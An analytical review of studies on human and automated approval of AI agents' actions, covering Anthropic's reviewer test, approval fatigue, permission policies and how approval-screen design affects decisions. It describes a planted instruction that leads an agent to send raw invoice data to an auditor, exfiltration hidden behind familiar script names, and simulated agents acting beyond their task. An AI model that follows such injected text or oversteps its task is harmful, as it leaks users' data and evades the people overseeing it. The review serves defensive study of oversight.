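### Anthropic's test of human reviewers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work with Claude Code. They worked in a test environment, and they knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Auto mode's classifier judged the same commands. The published totals imply this breakdown:

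| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked 143 commands, or 13.6 per cent, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89.0 per cent. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

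This decline fits *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to prompts as prompts accumulate. But Anthropic does not explain in its account how it chose when the dangerous command would appear. If it appeared at a set time, people who clicked fastest would have seen more prompts beforehand, and some of the decline would reflect differences between people rather than fatigue.

The testers probably did worse in this setting than careful engineers would on their own systems, because they had no data to lose, were working in somebody else's environment, and had work to finish. The commands were designed to be clearly dangerous, which suits a classifier that looks for destructive commands, and judging them did not require the private knowledge that makes people useful. Anthropic also published the study to support making auto mode the default. Still, a gap of 75 percentage points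 is too large for these reservations to explain easily.

Anthropic's usage data offer weaker support. Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. The high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because if one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 per cent. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people examine some proposals more closely than others. However, a plan arrives once and covers the whole task, and users may reject it because it is poorly designed, so the 39 per cent does not measure how often they catch dangers.

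People can recognise dangerous commands when they are looking for them. In a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. They missed about a third of the threats, while testers in Anthropic's test missed 86 per cent. But the players knew to expect threats, which made up about a third of the commands. They also blocked many harmless commands, including 45 per cent of requests to clear a build folder. The difference in miss rates suggests that Anthropic's testers mostly weren't paying attention, and that many would have recognised the danger if they had been.

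In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), prompting people less often did not make their decisions stricter. The 113 participants, who do not work in software, each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The first group approved 40 per cent of the seven and the second approved 46 per cent.

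A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and then approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions they were asked about. The share of excessive actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that decided every case. However, a day of 18 actions is too short to produce much fatigue, and some approvals were hardly mistakes. For example, 30 of the 34 people in the first group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but which users could reasonably accept as a good idea.

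### How the form of a preview affects decisions

A reviewer may miss a danger because the preview omits it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

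Eighty volunteers were each assigned one of four versions of the approval screen, with 20 people per version. Each person judged six harmful and six harmless requests, so every version received 120 decisions of each kind.

| What the screen contained | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 66 | 110 | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 52 | 108 | 23.4 s |
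| The same, with the user's instruction and a full log | 39 | 105 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 29 | 103 | 33.2 s |

The last version quotes the user's restriction, links the relevant log entries, and states that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and is about to go to the auditor. It leaves the judgment to the reviewer, so the study does not test risk labels.

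Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Approvals of harmful requests fell from 55.0 per cent with the first version to 32.5 per cent with the full log. They fell further, to 24.2 per cent, when the same facts were arranged around the consequence, but after adjustment the 95 per cent interval for this step runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Hossain and colleagues would have needed about 460 independent decisions per version to detect an 8.3-point difference reliably, but they had only 120, which were not independent because each person made six.

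Half the requests in the study were harmful, a far higher share than in ordinary work. If only one request in a thousand were harmful, and people still refused harmful and harmless requests at the same rates as in the study, moving from the shortest screen to the best one would lead them to refuse about 190 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one they stopped. Reviewing a thousand operations at 33 seconds each would also take more than nine hours. Such a screen is therefore better suited to a few serious operations than to everything an agent proposes.

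People can fail to read facts that are on the screen. In the scalex.dev game, the threat players missed most often was "npm run analyze", a command that runs a script stored in the project. Players approved it 64.7 per cent of the time, although the agent's log, just above the prompt, included the script, which sent data to an outside address. They missed 52.5 per cent of threats hidden behind familiar script names, compared with 28.4 per cent of other attempts to steal data or run hostile code. It might have worked better to state next to the buttons that the command would send data to an unknown server, but the game did not test this.

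Such a statement creates a risk of its own if it is wrong. Hossain and colleagues cite work by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a clearer display helped people find an agent's errors faster but also increased their false confidence. Models that review operations make similar mistakes. One approved a risky database change because a test run on a small table had finished quickly.

The program that wrote the consequence statements could also act as a gate. Hossain and colleagues tested it with two small models. One of them caused unauthorised effects in 52 of 120 attacks without the gate and in six with it. The number of harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. When some of the agent's activity went unrecorded, the program returned "unknown" more often, and blocking every unknown reduced harmless completions to 76.7 per cent. Hossain and colleagues propose sending those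 cases to a person with a note of what information is missing, which is sensible if the person can find it.

### Trials that would settle the question

Most comparisons change the assessment and the gate together, so they can't show which one prevented the harm. A trial for people should keep the same operations, the same two buttons and the same consequences for pressing them, and vary only the assessment:

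| Assessment on the screen | What it would help to measure |
| --- | --- |
| None | How well people decide unaided |
| Filler of the same length | Whether any extra text makes people more cautious |
| A correct list of changes | The value of the facts |
| The same facts as one consequence | The value of arranging them |
| A risk label alone | Whether a label can replace the facts |
| A confident but wrong consequence | Whether people check what they read |

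The same approach would work for agents. Zhao and colleagues altered their forecasts only in the binding arrangement, where the gate could act on the judgement regardless of how the agent interpreted the text. Altering advisory forecasts would reveal more, because these can affect the outcome only through the agent. If correct and inverted forecasts led to the same actions, the agent would not be using their content.

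In a study with people, harmful operations should be rare, and participants should know the system and have something to lose if it breaks. Anthropic's design, with one dangerous command per person, is a good basis. If people catch 13.6 per cent of such commands unaided, detecting an improvement to 20 per cent would take about 530 people per version, or roughly 3,200 for all six versions. If a preview raised the rate to 30 per cent, about 100 people per version would be enough.
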